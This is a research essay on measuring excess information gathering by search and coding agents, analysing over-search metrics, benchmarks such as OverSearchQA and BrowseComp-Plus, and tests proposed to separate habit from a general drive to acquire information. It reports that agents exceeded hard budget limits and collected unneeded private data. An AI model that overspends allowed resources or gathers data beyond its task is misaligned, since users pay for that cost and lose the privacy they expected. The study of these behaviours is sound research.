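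Anthropic later accepted that some users had received worse results. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it attributed these to the lower effort setting, a bug introduced on 26 March that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning, and a 16 April instruction to write less. The company had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

This supports the complaint about quality, but not the use of the ratio to measure it. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the earliest change on Anthropic's list. The new model, its new way of thinking and the change in the user's work could each have caused that drop. The March bug might even have raised the ratio, making quality look better, since an agent that forgets why it opened a file may well open it again.

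The share of edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read is better evidence of carelessness, because it concerns the file the agent was about to change. But it also depends on the counting rule, since a file that the agent read much earlier, or that a subagent read for it, could appear in the log as unread.

In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. If the company ran the same tasks at both settings and published the reads, edits and success rates, we could tell whether the lost reading had been useful.

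## Documents and searches that research agents need

A research agent's answer doesn't show which documents the agent had to read, whereas a coding agent's patch at least shows which code had to change. The model may have known the answer already, or many pages may state the same fact, so that any one of them would have been enough. An open-ended report, such as a survey of flood defences, has no single correct text from which to infer the documents needed. Researchers have therefore concentrated on questions with short answers, and many of their tests check whether the agent could have given the same answer with less searching.

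Suppose someone asks which river runs through the birthplace of the founder of a bicycle company. The agent searches for the founder and finds a biography, searches for the founder's birthplace, and then names the river from memory.

### Answering the query without the search

In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested individual steps of two search agents, R1-Searcher and Search-R1, both built on a small Qwen2.5 model. They stopped each run just before a search and told the model to answer the query from its own knowledge and the text it already had. If another model judged this answer equivalent to the one the agent gave after searching, they counted the step as an over-search. For steps without a search, they compared the agent's answer with one from GPT-4o and counted a mismatch as an under-search.

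Over-search rate = over-searches / all steps with a search

Under-search rate = under-searches / all steps without a search

In the bicycle example, the second search is an over-search if the biography already gives the birthplace. If the agent also names the wrong river, the run has an over-search rate of 1/2 and an under-search rate of 1/1. The two rates have different denominators, so they can't be added.

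The first two columns of results cover four sets of questions that require several facts. The last column covers only one of those sets, MuSiQue, which gives the number of facts each question links together.

| Agent | Over-search rate | Under-search rate | Runs with more searches than linked facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | 20.2% | 63.0% | 10.6% |
| Search-R1 | 27.7% | 34.0% | 51.2% |

The agents have similar over-search rates, but Search-R1 ran more searches than there were linked facts nearly five times as often. Many of its extra searches may have been retries after a poor result, which a simple count would include as excess.

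Wu and colleagues describe over-searches as steps the model could have answered correctly without searching, but their procedure only checks that the model's answers with and without the search match. A model that recalls the wrong birthplace and then misreads a page as confirming it would also produce a match. The under-search rate has a similar weakness, because some errors come from faulty reasoning that a search wouldn't have corrected.

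The added instruction may also change the model's behaviour. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that tool-calling scores can vary substantially with the system prompt and with how the software carries history forward.

*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later replaced this procedure by giving the model each search query as a standalone question. The paper reports reducing the over-search rate to 2.3% from over 27% in earlier work, but the earlier figure comes from the old test. On the new test, the six comparison models had over-search rates between 3.8% and 8.4%. The one with the same base model and training algorithm had a rate of 5.2%, so the like-for-like improvement is from 5.2% to 2.3%.

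The new test probably gives lower rates partly because it no longer shows the model what it has already found. In the bicycle example, if the model can't recall the birthplace, the second search counts as necessary even when the biography it just read states it. The standalone test can detect searches for facts the model can recall, but not searches for facts it has just read.

A low over-search rate can also come from searching too little. *HiPRAG* includes two versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model:

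| Version | Over-search rate | Under-search rate | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reluctant to search | 4.9% | 52.7% | 58.8% |
| Readier to search | 6.6% | 16.9% | 63.3% |

The second version looks slightly more wasteful but made far fewer errors when it didn't search. Despite such results, step-level tests are still uncommon. *CARE-PO* (2026) notes that most measurements of tool overuse are totals for whole runs, which don't show which calls were redundant.

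### The fewest searches that led to a correct answer

In *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) assume that each question has a minimum number of tool calls for a given model, which they estimate as the fewest calls in any correct run. If four correct runs on the bicycle question made two, three, three and five searches, the estimated minimum is two, and the runs made zero, one, one and three extra searches. For a model that remembered the founder's name, the minimum for that question might be one.

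Measuring need as the fewest searches in any of a model's successful runs makes it explicit that need depends on the model, but it also makes the estimate sensitive to luck. Suppose a model skips the search and guesses correctly in 10% of runs. The chance that at least one run sets the minimum to zero is 41% with five runs and 88% with 20, so more testing can make the same agent look more wasteful.

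Tang and colleagues reduce this problem by running each question several times without search and several times with it. A question doesn't need a search if the model answers it correctly without one at least a set number of times. It needs one if every attempt without search fails and at least one with search succeeds. All other questions remain undetermined, including those the model answered correctly without search but too rarely to rule out luck.

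Even a good estimate of the context a task requires applies only to the model that produced it. *CARE-PO* points out that a minimum taken from a model's own runs shifts as the model changes, so two versions of an agent may be judged against different minimums on the same question.

Wang and colleagues also define tool productivity as the number of correct answers divided by the total number of tool calls. An agent can score higher on this measure by searching less, even if it becomes less accurate. In tests by Tang and colleagues on seven sets of questions, the 7-billion-parameter HiPRAG agent was the most accurate, at 49.8%, and averaged 2.19 searches per question. Dividing the accuracy by the number of searches gives about 0.23 correct answers per search, the lowest of the five search agents tested. Tang and colleagues' own agent, SAAS, was 48.7% accurate and averaged 0.97 searches, or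 about 0.50 correct answers per search. The base model answered 29.1% of the questions correctly without searching, which would make its productivity infinite.

Another way to estimate the minimum is to shorten a single run. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) forced early answers, much as Choi and colleagues did, in runs that had ended correctly. They defined the optimum as the smallest number of searches, including zero, that still gave a correct answer. Across six models, the average was 0.620 searches per question, compared with an optimum of 0.364.

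Xie and colleagues report that the models made 70.5% more searches than necessary, which means about 41% of their searches were unnecessary. These figures exclude every question the models got wrong, where they may have searched much more or much less than they should have.

The method can underestimate or overestimate how many searches a task needs. If the agent guesses the answer correctly before its first search, the optimum is set to zero. The method also removes searches only from the end, so it can't detect a useless one near the start. If the first two searches found nothing and the third found the answer, the optimum is three.

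### Questions that have no answer

Xie and colleagues also tested agents on questions that no amount of searching could answer. They define over-searching as continuing to search after reaching the correct outcome. A single run can be right by luck or switch between right and wrong, so they look for over-searching in averages, as resource use that keeps rising after accuracy has stopped improving.

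The OverSearchQA benchmark has 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable. Some of these concern unknown facts, such as the winner of the 2030 World Cup. Others contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the US state. The benchmark matches the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and meaning. An agent is correct on an unanswerable question if it withholds a direct answer, for example by asking for clarification.

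Tokens Per Correctness (TPC) combines cost and accuracy:

TPC = Σ (g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses

For each question, g is the number of tokens the model generates, x is the number of input tokens, and s is the number of searches. The sum covers all questions, including those the agent gets wrong. Suppose an agent attempts four questions, first without searching and then with one search each:

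| Condition | Tokens generated per question | Input tokens per question | Cost per question | Correct | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 200 | 100 | 225 | 2 of 4 | 900/2 = 450 |
| One search | 300 | 2,000 | 1,300 | 3 of 4 | 5,200/3 ≈ 1,733 |

The searches produced another correct response and almost quadrupled TPC. Xie and colleagues would count this as over-searching, because they include cases where cost grows faster than accuracy. But the searches were worthwhile if a correct response is worth more than the 4,300 units of cost they added. TPC doesn't include the value of a correct response, so a rise in TPC can't show that the searches were unnecessary.

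The weight of 500 tokens per search is also questionable. The paper derives it from prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million generated tokens, but at those prices one search costs as much as 8,333 tokens. Using 8,333 as the weight would raise the second TPC in the example to about 12,200.

The main comparison covers nine models, each allowed up to ten searches per question. These are the averages:

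| Condition | Correct on answerable questions | Correct on unanswerable questions | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 55.5% | 53.6% | 382 |
| With search | 68.8% | 47.7% | 765 |

Search made models somewhat worse at recognizing unanswerable questions, but for most models this loss was much smaller than the gain on answerable questions. More than half of the total drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by an average of only 2.5 percentage points, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. The paper reports an average of 54.7% on unanswerable questions without search, but its nine individual scores average 53.6%.

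The clearest evidence of over-searching comes from raising the search limit for one model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of question was 57.4% with no searches, 60.9% with up to three and 60.1% with up to 19. TPC, which measures the resources used per correct response, rose from 722 to 4,661 and then 9,120. Raising the limit from three to 19 therefore nearly doubled TPC without improving accuracy. These TPC values aren't comparable with those in the main experiment, where o4-mini's TPC was only 1,020 with a limit of ten.

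Models that reason longer also had higher TPC. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its TPC from 517 to 1,492. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 74.6% on answerable questions and fell from 46.6% to 45.4% on unanswerable ones, changes small enough to be noise. Xie and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoning encourages over-searching. But TPC also includes reasoning tokens, so the increase could come from longer thinking without extra searches. A version of o4-mini built for deep research reached a TPC of 38,900, about 38 times that of ordinary o4-mini with search.

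As conversations grew from one to nine turns, GPT-4o-mini became less likely to recognize an unanswerable final question if the earlier questions had answers. When the earlier questions were also unanswerable, its accuracy held steady or improved slightly. TPC rose with conversation length in every case, possibly partly because the model had a longer history to process.

Some of an agent's searching seems to depend on how its task is described. When six models were told they could decline to answer, their accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and TPC fell from 733 to 555. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 percentage points.

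### Whether the gathered text contains an answer

The tests so far require rerunning a model, and most also require a reference answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) needs neither, because it judges only the question and the gathered text. It calls a context sufficient if it supports at least one plausible answer to the question. Sufficiency in this sense doesn't depend on which model reads the text.

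For example, a note that Ali lives in Paris is not sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instructions and one example, agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. Checking whether the text contained the reference answer agreed with them in 81%. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's accuracy runs from about 87% to 96%.

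Researchers could measure redundant searching by running the classifier after each search and counting the searches that follow the first "sufficient" verdict. However, repeated checks would make a false positive more likely. The classifier's published precision and recall imply about four false positives among 53 insufficient contexts, or 7.5%. If an agent needed six searches, the classifier would check five insufficient contexts first and would have roughly a one in three chance of wrongly accepting at least one. This assumes the errors are independent, which they probably aren't when each context includes the previous one.

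The classifier also doesn't show whether a particular model could answer the question. In experiments by Joren and colleagues, leading models answered correctly in 35–62% of cases with insufficient context. Some had memorized the missing facts, while others guessed correctly on questions with few possible answers. A model may therefore need less than a sufficient context. Models also gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient.

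Still, the classifier has an important advantage as a test of excess, because it uses only text the agent already had. The agent could in principle have made the same judgement before searching again.

### Documents labelled as evidence

Another approach is to fix the collection of documents and label the ones that support each answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions designed to be hard to answer by browsing the web. A typical question describes a person or thing through several obscure clues.

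To build BrowseComp-Plus, researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and had it find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking the pages, marking the passages that justified each clue and looking for replacements where evidence was missing. The finished benchmark has 830 questions and a collection of 100,195 documents. On average, the collection includes 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 documents containing the answer itself, and 76 misleading search results per question.

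Recall is the share of the evidence documents that the agent's searches returned. The table shows results from August 2025 with two search tools: BM25, which matches keywords, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares meanings.

| Model | Search tool | Accuracy | Recall | Average searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | BM25 | 55.9% | 61.7% | 23.2 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3 | 70.1% | 79.0% | 21.7 |
| o3 | BM25 | 49.3% | 56.6% | 25.9 |
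| o3 | Qwen3 | 63.5% | 73.2% | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | BM25 | 15.5% | 23.0% | 11.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3 | 36.1% | 50.8% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | BM25 | 14.6% | 16.4% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 | 35.4% | 36.9% | 8.7 |

These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably score much higher. The effect of the search tool is more lasting. With the better tool, every model in the table answered more questions correctly with fewer searches, so the number of searches a question needs depends on the tool as well as the model.

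On these questions, agents usually failed when they searched little. At low reasoning effort, the open model gpt-oss-120B averaged 2.2 searches with the Qwen3 tool and answered 24.9% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 37.6% at medium effort, with an average of 9.6 searches, and to 42.9% at high effort, with 18.4. The later searches seem to have added less, although higher effort also gave the model more time to reason about what it had found.

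The labelled documents are largely sufficient. When GPT-4.1 received all of them at the start, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, and annotators confirmed that the documents also contained the answers to the rest. Memory probably contributed little, since GPT-4.1 answered only 14.6% correctly when it searched with BM25. The result doesn't show that each document was necessary. Testing that would require removing them one at a time, as in the deletion tests on code, which Chen and colleagues didn't do.

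Recall doesn't measure how many unneeded documents an agent retrieved, and the paper doesn't report precision for the search results, but its averages allow a rough estimate. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents, so GPT-5's 21.7 searches with the Qwen3 tool returned about 109 results. A recall of 79% corresponds to about 4.8 evidence documents, or roughly 4% of the results. If searches returned some documents more than once, evidence documents made up a larger share of the distinct documents. This share is weak evidence about the agent's choices, because the tool always returns five documents per search.

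Unlabelled documents can also be useful. Chen and colleagues tested a larger collection by adding web pages until it had nearly 9.8 million documents. The share of evidence that the Qwen3 tool placed in its first five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. Some of the new pages in the first five results may have supported the answer despite being unlabelled. But the accuracy of Qwen3-32B also fell, from 10.4% to 7.1%, so most of the new pages probably didn't help. The uncertainty is greater in newer tests. *CORE* (2026) uses a version of the benchmark with 553 million web documents, far too many for people to label.

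### Documents that rule answers out

An agent's citations can be an incomplete record of what it needed. With the Qwen3 tool, GPT-5 cited an average of 4.3 documents per answer, and 83% of its citations were to labelled evidence. But its searches returned 79% of the labelled evidence and its citations covered only 62%, so it left about a fifth of the evidence it found uncited.

Citations are even less likely to include documents that eliminated wrong answers. Suppose a question describes a scientist through five clues, and four people fit the first two. The agent reads one page about each of the three wrong candidates, rules them out by birth year or university, and then cites two pages about the person who fits. A measure based on citations would count only those two pages as needed, although the agent might have chosen the wrong person without the other three.

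The evidence labels have the same gap, because o3 already had the correct answer when it collected the pages and did not need documents about anyone else. An agent that reads such documents to rule out alternatives therefore scores lower on precision, as in the security reviews of VulContextBench.

Results from OverSearchQA suggest that documents indicating a question has no answer can determine whether a model declines to answer it. Six models correctly declined in 89–99% of cases when all the relevant evidence returned by a search indicated that the question had no answer, but in only 16–20% when all of it seemed to support an answer. The questions in the two groups differed, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. Xie and colleagues found that documents indicating no answer made up only 13–22% of search results for unanswerable questions.

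### Searches that check an answer

Suppose an agent is 80% sure where the founder of the bicycle company was born and searches to check. Over 100 questions like this, 80 searches confirm what the agent believed and 20 correct a mistake. The step-level tests count the 80 confirmations as over-searches. The minimum-call standard also counts them as over-searches if another run answered correctly from memory.

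But the agent couldn't have known which 80 searches to skip. By the value of information, it should search every time if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than five searches.

The error rates in *Search Wisely* suggest that many checks were reasonable. Search-R1 was wrong in 34% of the steps where it didn't search. In about 72% of the steps where it did search, its answer differed from the one it gave without searching, though not every change was an improvement. An agent whose memory is this unreliable should skip a search only if it can tell which of its beliefs it can trust.

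Some models are poor at telling when they have enough evidence. In BrowseComp-Plus, each agent stated its confidence in its final answer. With the Qwen3 search tool, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9 percentage points for GPT-5 but 55 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also made fewer than half as many searches as GPT-5 and found less than half as much of the evidence, so it probably stopped too early rather than searching more efficiently.

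The sufficient-context classifier doesn't count the model's memory as gathered text, so the first search to confirm a remembered belief isn't redundant. But if the task is to find someone's birthplace, a search for a second source counts as redundant once one page states it, even if that page is an anonymous fan site and the second source is a birth register. Joren and colleagues deliberately allow a sufficient context to contain a wrong answer, so the classifier can't show whether the agent had reason to doubt its source.

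The reasonable amount of checking also depends on how the answer will be used. Xie and colleagues accept stopping early in casual conversation but consider longer searches justified in medical diagnosis, where they may prevent an error. They regard over-searching as a less meaningful concept in legal research, which demands exhaustive coverage. An open-ended report can also require exhaustive coverage, because a claim that no other study exists depends on all the searches that found nothing.

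## Tests for gathering beyond what the task needs

*ContextBench* reports a file precision of 0.71 for GPT-5 in mini-SWE-agent, meaning that about three in ten files were counted as surplus. The agents that Kim and colleagues studied averaged between 0.08 and 0.12, with about nine in ten files counted as surplus. Most of this gap comes from how the two teams counted, so neither figure shows whether agents gather too much. A better test is to vary one feature of a task and see how the agent's reading changes.

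### Why one benchmark reports 0.7 and the other 0.1

The choice of scaffold explains part of the gap. Two scaffolds appear in both sets of results, and the difference is smaller for them than the sevenfold gap between the headline figures:

| Scaffold | *ContextBench*, GPT-5 | Kim and colleagues, seven models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 0.54 | 0.12 | 4.5 |
| OpenHands | 0.40 | 0.08 | 5.0 |

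The size of the reference explains more. *ContextBench* labels about four files per task as needed, whereas the reference patches that Kim and colleagues used change 1.4. If an agent views eight files and finds everything in the reference, its precision is 4/8 = 0.50 with the larger reference and 1.4/8 = 0.18 with the smaller one. This accounts for a factor of about 2.9 and leaves a factor of 1.6 for SWE-agent and 1.8 for OpenHands. The split is rough because it assumes that agents find the same share of either reference. The tasks also differ, since *ContextBench* favours fixes that spread across several files.

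Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how each study records what the agent gathered. Kim and colleagues count every file an agent viewed, while *ContextBench* scores the agent's own final list. The models also differ, since Kim and colleagues' averages include small ones such as Qwen3-8B.

Precision in the original export run varied just as widely, from 0.11 to 1.00, although the agent's reading was the same each time.

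Precision can therefore be used to rank agents that one team tested on the same tasks with the same counting rules. But an agent can have low precision for several reasons, some of which don't involve gathering more than the task needs.

### What could make an agent read so much

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Reasonable uncertainty | The agent reads more when it is less sure or when a mistake would cost more, and stops once it has good grounds to |
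| Reading costs the agent nothing | Reading falls when each read has a price that the agent knows about |
| Checking its work | Reads cluster after edits and concern code the edit could affect. They fall when reliable test results are available |
| Poor search skill | Most surplus reads come before the agent finds the needed code, and supplying that code removes them |
| A habit from training | The agent makes similar reads on every task of a familiar kind, whether or not they help, and makes more of them as training continues |
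| A general tendency to acquire information | The agent opens irrelevant but informative material even at a price and in unfamiliar settings |

Several of these can be true of the same run. Reading to resolve reasonable uncertainty or to make sensible checks is not excess gathering, because the agent had grounds to read. An agent that reads freely because it isn't charged for tokens may also be choosing well given its incentives, although its user pays for them.

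A habit and a general tendency to gather information are the hardest to tell apart, because training could produce either one and both would lead a coding agent to open the README on every task. A habit learned on repositories should weaken when the agent does a different kind of task, such as booking hotels, but a general tendency should persist. Only the general tendency would fit the idea that agents come to treat information as useful for almost any goal.

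Ding and colleagues note that agents often follow fixed routines, such as SWE-agent starting by reading through the codebase. This could be a habit, but the scaffold's instructions could also produce it.

Six tests could separate these explanations:

| Test | Outcome measure | Control | Likely false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the needed files at the start | Files read afterwards | The same number of unrelated files | The agent can't tell that the set is complete |
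| Use tasks that need no repository context | Files read per task | Similar tasks that do need context | The agent has to look before it can know that nothing is needed |
| Put a price on each read | Change in reads and success as the price rises | The same notice with a price of zero | The agent is bad at budgeting or at estimating its own chances |
| Count reads after a correct final edit | Reads between that edit and submission | Runs in which the agent sees passing test results | The agent is sensibly checking its work |
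| Offer interesting but irrelevant files | Share of runs in which the agent opens them | Dull files that look equally relevant | The file seems useful, or a broad search displays it |
| Compare training checkpoints on fixed tasks | Change in reads as training continues | A copy of the model trained with a price on reads | The later model knows more, so fewer of its reads are necessary |

Researchers have tried versions of some of these, though seldom to measure excess.

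### Supplying the needed files first

*Agent Retrieval Bench* includes a small pilot of the first test. Codex with GPT-5.5 could list folders, search, read files and submit a set of up to three, with a limit of 16 tool calls and 8,000 tokens of reading. On each of 45 samples, it made one run from each of several starting points. These are the averages for four of them:

| Files supplied at the start | Runs that had a labelled file at some point | Tool calls | Tokens read after the start | F1 of the submitted files |
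|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 3.7 | 2,137 | 0.32 |
| Random unlabelled files | 73% | 8.5 | 3,682 | 0.34 |
| Files chosen by two search tools combined | 80% | 5.4 | 1,857 | 0.40 |
| The labelled files | 100% | 4.2 | 1,736 | 0.63 |

An agent that started with the labelled files still read 81% as many tokens as one that started with nothing, and made slightly more tool calls. This is weak evidence that agents keep reading regardless of need, because the agent that started with nothing probably read too little. In about half of its runs, it stopped without having found any labelled file.

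Random starting files make a better control because they, like the labelled files, give the agent something to read at the start. Compared with them, the labelled files cut tool calls and tokens by about half, so GPT-5.5 evidently responded to what it already had. But this control isn't neutral either, because irrelevant files may have prompted the agent to search harder. Much of that extra searching was useful, as the share of runs with a labelled file rose from 51% to 73%.

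Some of the remaining reading was probably reasonable, because an agent can't directly tell whether it started with all the files it needs and has to look around to find out. The F1 of 0.63 is not clear evidence of poor judgement either. These samples have about 1.5 labelled files on average, so an agent that always submitted three files, including every labelled one, would score roughly 0.6. The agent may have treated the limit as a target.

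The agent couldn't edit code or run tests, so the pilot doesn't show which reads a repair would have needed. *Agent Retrieval Bench* proposes a follow-up on tasks with tests, in which only the starting files vary and the resolve rate is the main outcome. Measuring excess reading would require another condition, in which the agent is also told that the supplied files are sufficient. If the agent kept reading, it would be much harder to attribute that to uncertainty about whether it had enough.

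### Tasks that need nothing from the repository

The same benchmark has 82 cases in which no file in the repository is the right answer. In 50 of them, a real issue came from another project, an outside service or the user's mistake. The other 32 are artificial and pair an issue with the wrong repository.

In one of the 50, a user of the testing tool pytest reported an error on Windows with Python 3.13.0. The cause was a defect in Python itself, and the user had already linked to a similar report about Python.

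These results concern search tools, not agents. Each tool had to reject a query if its best match scored below a threshold. When calibrated on all the cases together, a keyword tool rejected all 32 mismatched repositories but only 34% of the 50 real issues. When the tools were calibrated and tested without the artificial cases, rejection made every tool worse overall. The keyword tool's success rate fell from 49.9% to 29.4% because the threshold also blocked many queries that had useful answers. These tools' scores are evidently a poor signal that nothing useful exists, but we can't infer from this that an agent would keep reading.

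Running agents on the 50 real issues would be informative if researchers didn't expect zero reads. An agent should probably look at some of pytest before it attributes an issue to Python. A cleaner task would ask for a short, fully specified function, so that the answer doesn't depend on the repository.

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a question needs web search by comparing each model's answers without the tool, after a forced call, and when free to choose whether to call it. A question needs the tool if the model's answer without it falls below an acceptable score. The benefit of the call is the score after a forced call minus the score without the tool.

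In one task, models described 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs, and a language model judged the facts in the descriptions. The last column shows the result of choosing the better option for each question after seeing both scores.

| Model | Score without search | Score with forced search | Score when free to choose | Searched when free to choose | Best possible score and search rate |
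|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94, with 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81, with 61% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 95% | 0.87, with 60% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88, with 51% |

Qwen3-30B-IT searched far more often than the best policy, and Mistral never searched. GPT-5.5 searched at close to the best rate, so a count of its searches would not show a problem, but it gained nothing from searching, which suggests that it searched on the wrong questions.

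The best possible scores are too high to be a fair standard because picking the higher of two noisy scores gives an apparent gain even if search makes no difference. GPT-5.5 ran at a temperature of 1, so its scores vary between runs. Search lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on 32% of the questions where it had done well alone, but some of those good scores were lucky and would have fallen on a second attempt even without search.

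Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to judging a call by the information the model had beforehand. They trained a small classifier to predict whether a tool call was needed, using the model's internal activations before any call. When the classifier decided whether to search, Qwen3-30B-IT searched on 68% of the questions instead of 95%, and its score fell only from 0.82 to 0.81. On difficult arithmetic problems, Gemma3-27B used a free calculator 94% of the time and scored 0.56. With the classifier, it used the calculator 29% of the time and scored 0.59.

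The model therefore already contained the information needed to avoid many of those calls, though perhaps not in a form it could use. The method isn't reliable everywhere. For Mistral on the same arithmetic problems, it raised calculator use from 5% to 43%, and the score fell from 0.51 to 0.43.

### Putting a price on reads

A price makes it possible to calculate how much reading is worthwhile. In one task by Ding and colleagues, a model can answer a question at once or retrieve a document first, which multiplies its reward by γ. It should retrieve when

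γ × P(correct after retrieval) ≥ P(correct now)

If retrieval would make the model 80% likely to be right and γ is 0.9, retrieving is worth 0.72, so the model should retrieve if it is 60% sure and answer if it is 75% sure.

Their file-reading task is closer to coding. An agent has to load a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which quotation mark the file uses, or whether to skip a header row. The filename gives a hint, and the most likely option for each setting is right about 67% of the time. If the three settings are independent, the agent has about a 30% chance of guessing all three correctly. It can check one setting at a time or run its code and see what happens, but either action reduces the reward.

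Agents trained on this task by reinforcement learning did not learn the best policy, even though their training included the link between filenames and formats. They did better when a separate predictor gave them the probabilities. An agent that ignores the penalty for gathering information may therefore have misjudged the probabilities, rather than being biased toward gathering more.

Tests with fixed budgets had similar results. On a benchmark with priced tools, *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) found that agents often exceeded hard limits, and that reporting costs in the prompt didn't reliably prevent this. Wu and colleagues also found frequent overspending, and some models responded counterproductively to cost information.

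Models also spent their limited calls on the wrong questions. This is partly because the scoring rule counts calls in the order a model makes them and drops the rest once the budget runs out. A model that judged each question correctly on its own would still lose its most valuable calls if they came late.

An agent that uses too much of its budget on searches could be bad at budgeting in general. Researchers could check this by deducting the same amount for an action that yields no information, such as formatting a file. An agent that overuses both actions equally is bad at budgeting, while one that overuses only searches shows some evidence of a habit or tendency to gather information.

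The price also has to cover everything a read costs. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) adds the two parts together:

Total cost = token cost + Σ (calls to tool i × price of tool i)

Suppose each search costs $0.005 and a million tokens cost $1. Three searches that add 20,000 tokens in total would then cost $0.015 + $0.02 = $0.035. Opening a local file has no tool fee, but the tokens it adds still cost money.

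Tests must measure success as well as reads, since a penalty on reading can also suppress reading that the task requires. Across four sets of multi-step questions, *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) found that a larger budget did not always improve results. The main gains came from a controller that decided how to use each unit of a tight budget. If an outside controller can save searches without losing accuracy, some of the agent's own searches were unnecessary, but this doesn't explain why the agent made them.

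### Reading after a correct final edit

Once an agent has made the last edit to a patch that passes the tests, nothing it reads afterward can affect the patch. Counting these later reads requires only the trajectory and the test result, so there is no need to agree on which files the task needed.

The agent doesn't know at that point that the hidden tests will pass, so if it changed how `export.py` requests pages, it is sensible to check the other callers of `pager.py`. Showing the agent the passing results would remove much of its reason to look. If it kept reading anyway, especially files unrelated to the edit, that would be better evidence that it gathers more than the task needs.

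The count also misses runs in which the agent kept working and spoiled a good patch. Kim and colleagues found 97 failed runs in which the agent made an edit closely resembling the developers' fix, then overwrote or corrupted it. The median gap between the two edits was six steps. In a Matplotlib task, GPT-5 made a correct edit at turn 48 and a damaging one at turn 70.

Those runs show that continuing can do harm, but the harm came from editing. Kim and colleagues don't report how much the agents read between the two edits, or whether something they read prompted the second. To include such runs, researchers could test every intermediate version of the patch and start counting at the first that passes. Kim and colleagues estimate that testing after each relevant edit could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40.

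### Irrelevant and private files

Suppose the accounting program's repository contains `outage_2019.md`, a lively account of a past failure that has nothing to do with exports. Researchers could put this file in half of the runs and a dull file of the same length, such as `hosting_2019.md`, in the other half. If the agent has a general tendency to acquire information, it should open the lively file more often. Both file names have to look equally relevant to the bug, and a file shouldn't count as opened just because lines from it appear in a broad search.

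Tests could instead use private files. Privacy researchers already test whether agents handle personal data properly. Their standard is data minimization, which *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as collecting, using or sharing only necessary personal information. Opening a file counts as collecting, but the available tests mostly cover use and sharing.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on GPT-4, Llama-3 and Claude models on simulated web tasks. An agent passed if it used sensitive information only where the task required it, but the agents were prone to using unnecessary details inadvertently. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether an agent's actions reveal a secret. For a shopping agent, the judge distinguishes messages that disclose the customer's real circumstances from those that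 invent circumstances or mention only the purchase.

Neither test measures an agent's tendency to gather, because both score what the agent mentions. An agent that opened every private file would still do well on both if it mentioned none of them, and one that repeated a detail from a page it had to read would do badly.

*Minim* (2026) provides labels that could support such a measurement. It scores each element of a web page from 0 to 10 on how sensitive it is and, separately, on how necessary it is to the task. The pages come from simulated shopping, Reddit and Gmail sites, with invented security codes and password prompts added. Minim uses the scores to filter a page before the agent sees it, so the agent never has to choose whether to look at a sensitive item. If the sensitive items were behind links instead, researchers could count how often an agent opened one with high sensitivity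 and low necessity.

Two problems would remain. First, an agent trained to respect privacy might avoid a salary file but still open every harmless file that looks interesting, which is a reason to include files like `outage_2019.md`. Second, as with code, nobody may know at the start which data a task needs. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* lists working out what data a request requires, and limiting access before this is known, among the unsolved difficulties. An agent that opens the wrong customer's record while looking for the right one has collected unnecessary data, but it may have had a good reason to open it.

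### Comparing training checkpoints

If training produces a habit of gathering more than a task needs, the agent should read more on the same tasks as training continues. The search agent that Tang and colleagues trained fits this pattern, since a growing share of its searches came after it had enough evidence.

But that agent was also learning to answer more questions without searching, so even if it had searched equally often at two checkpoints, more of its searches would have been unnecessary at the later one. Fixed tasks that need no gathering at either checkpoint avoid this problem, because any increase in reading must have another cause.

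The control is a copy of the model trained the same way, except that its reward includes a penalty for each read. If only the model trained without the penalty reads more than the task needs, the reward is the likely cause. This comparison can't distinguish a habit tied to the training tasks from a general tendency to gather too much, because the same reward could strengthen both. To tell them apart, researchers would also have to test both models on unfamiliar tasks with different tools.

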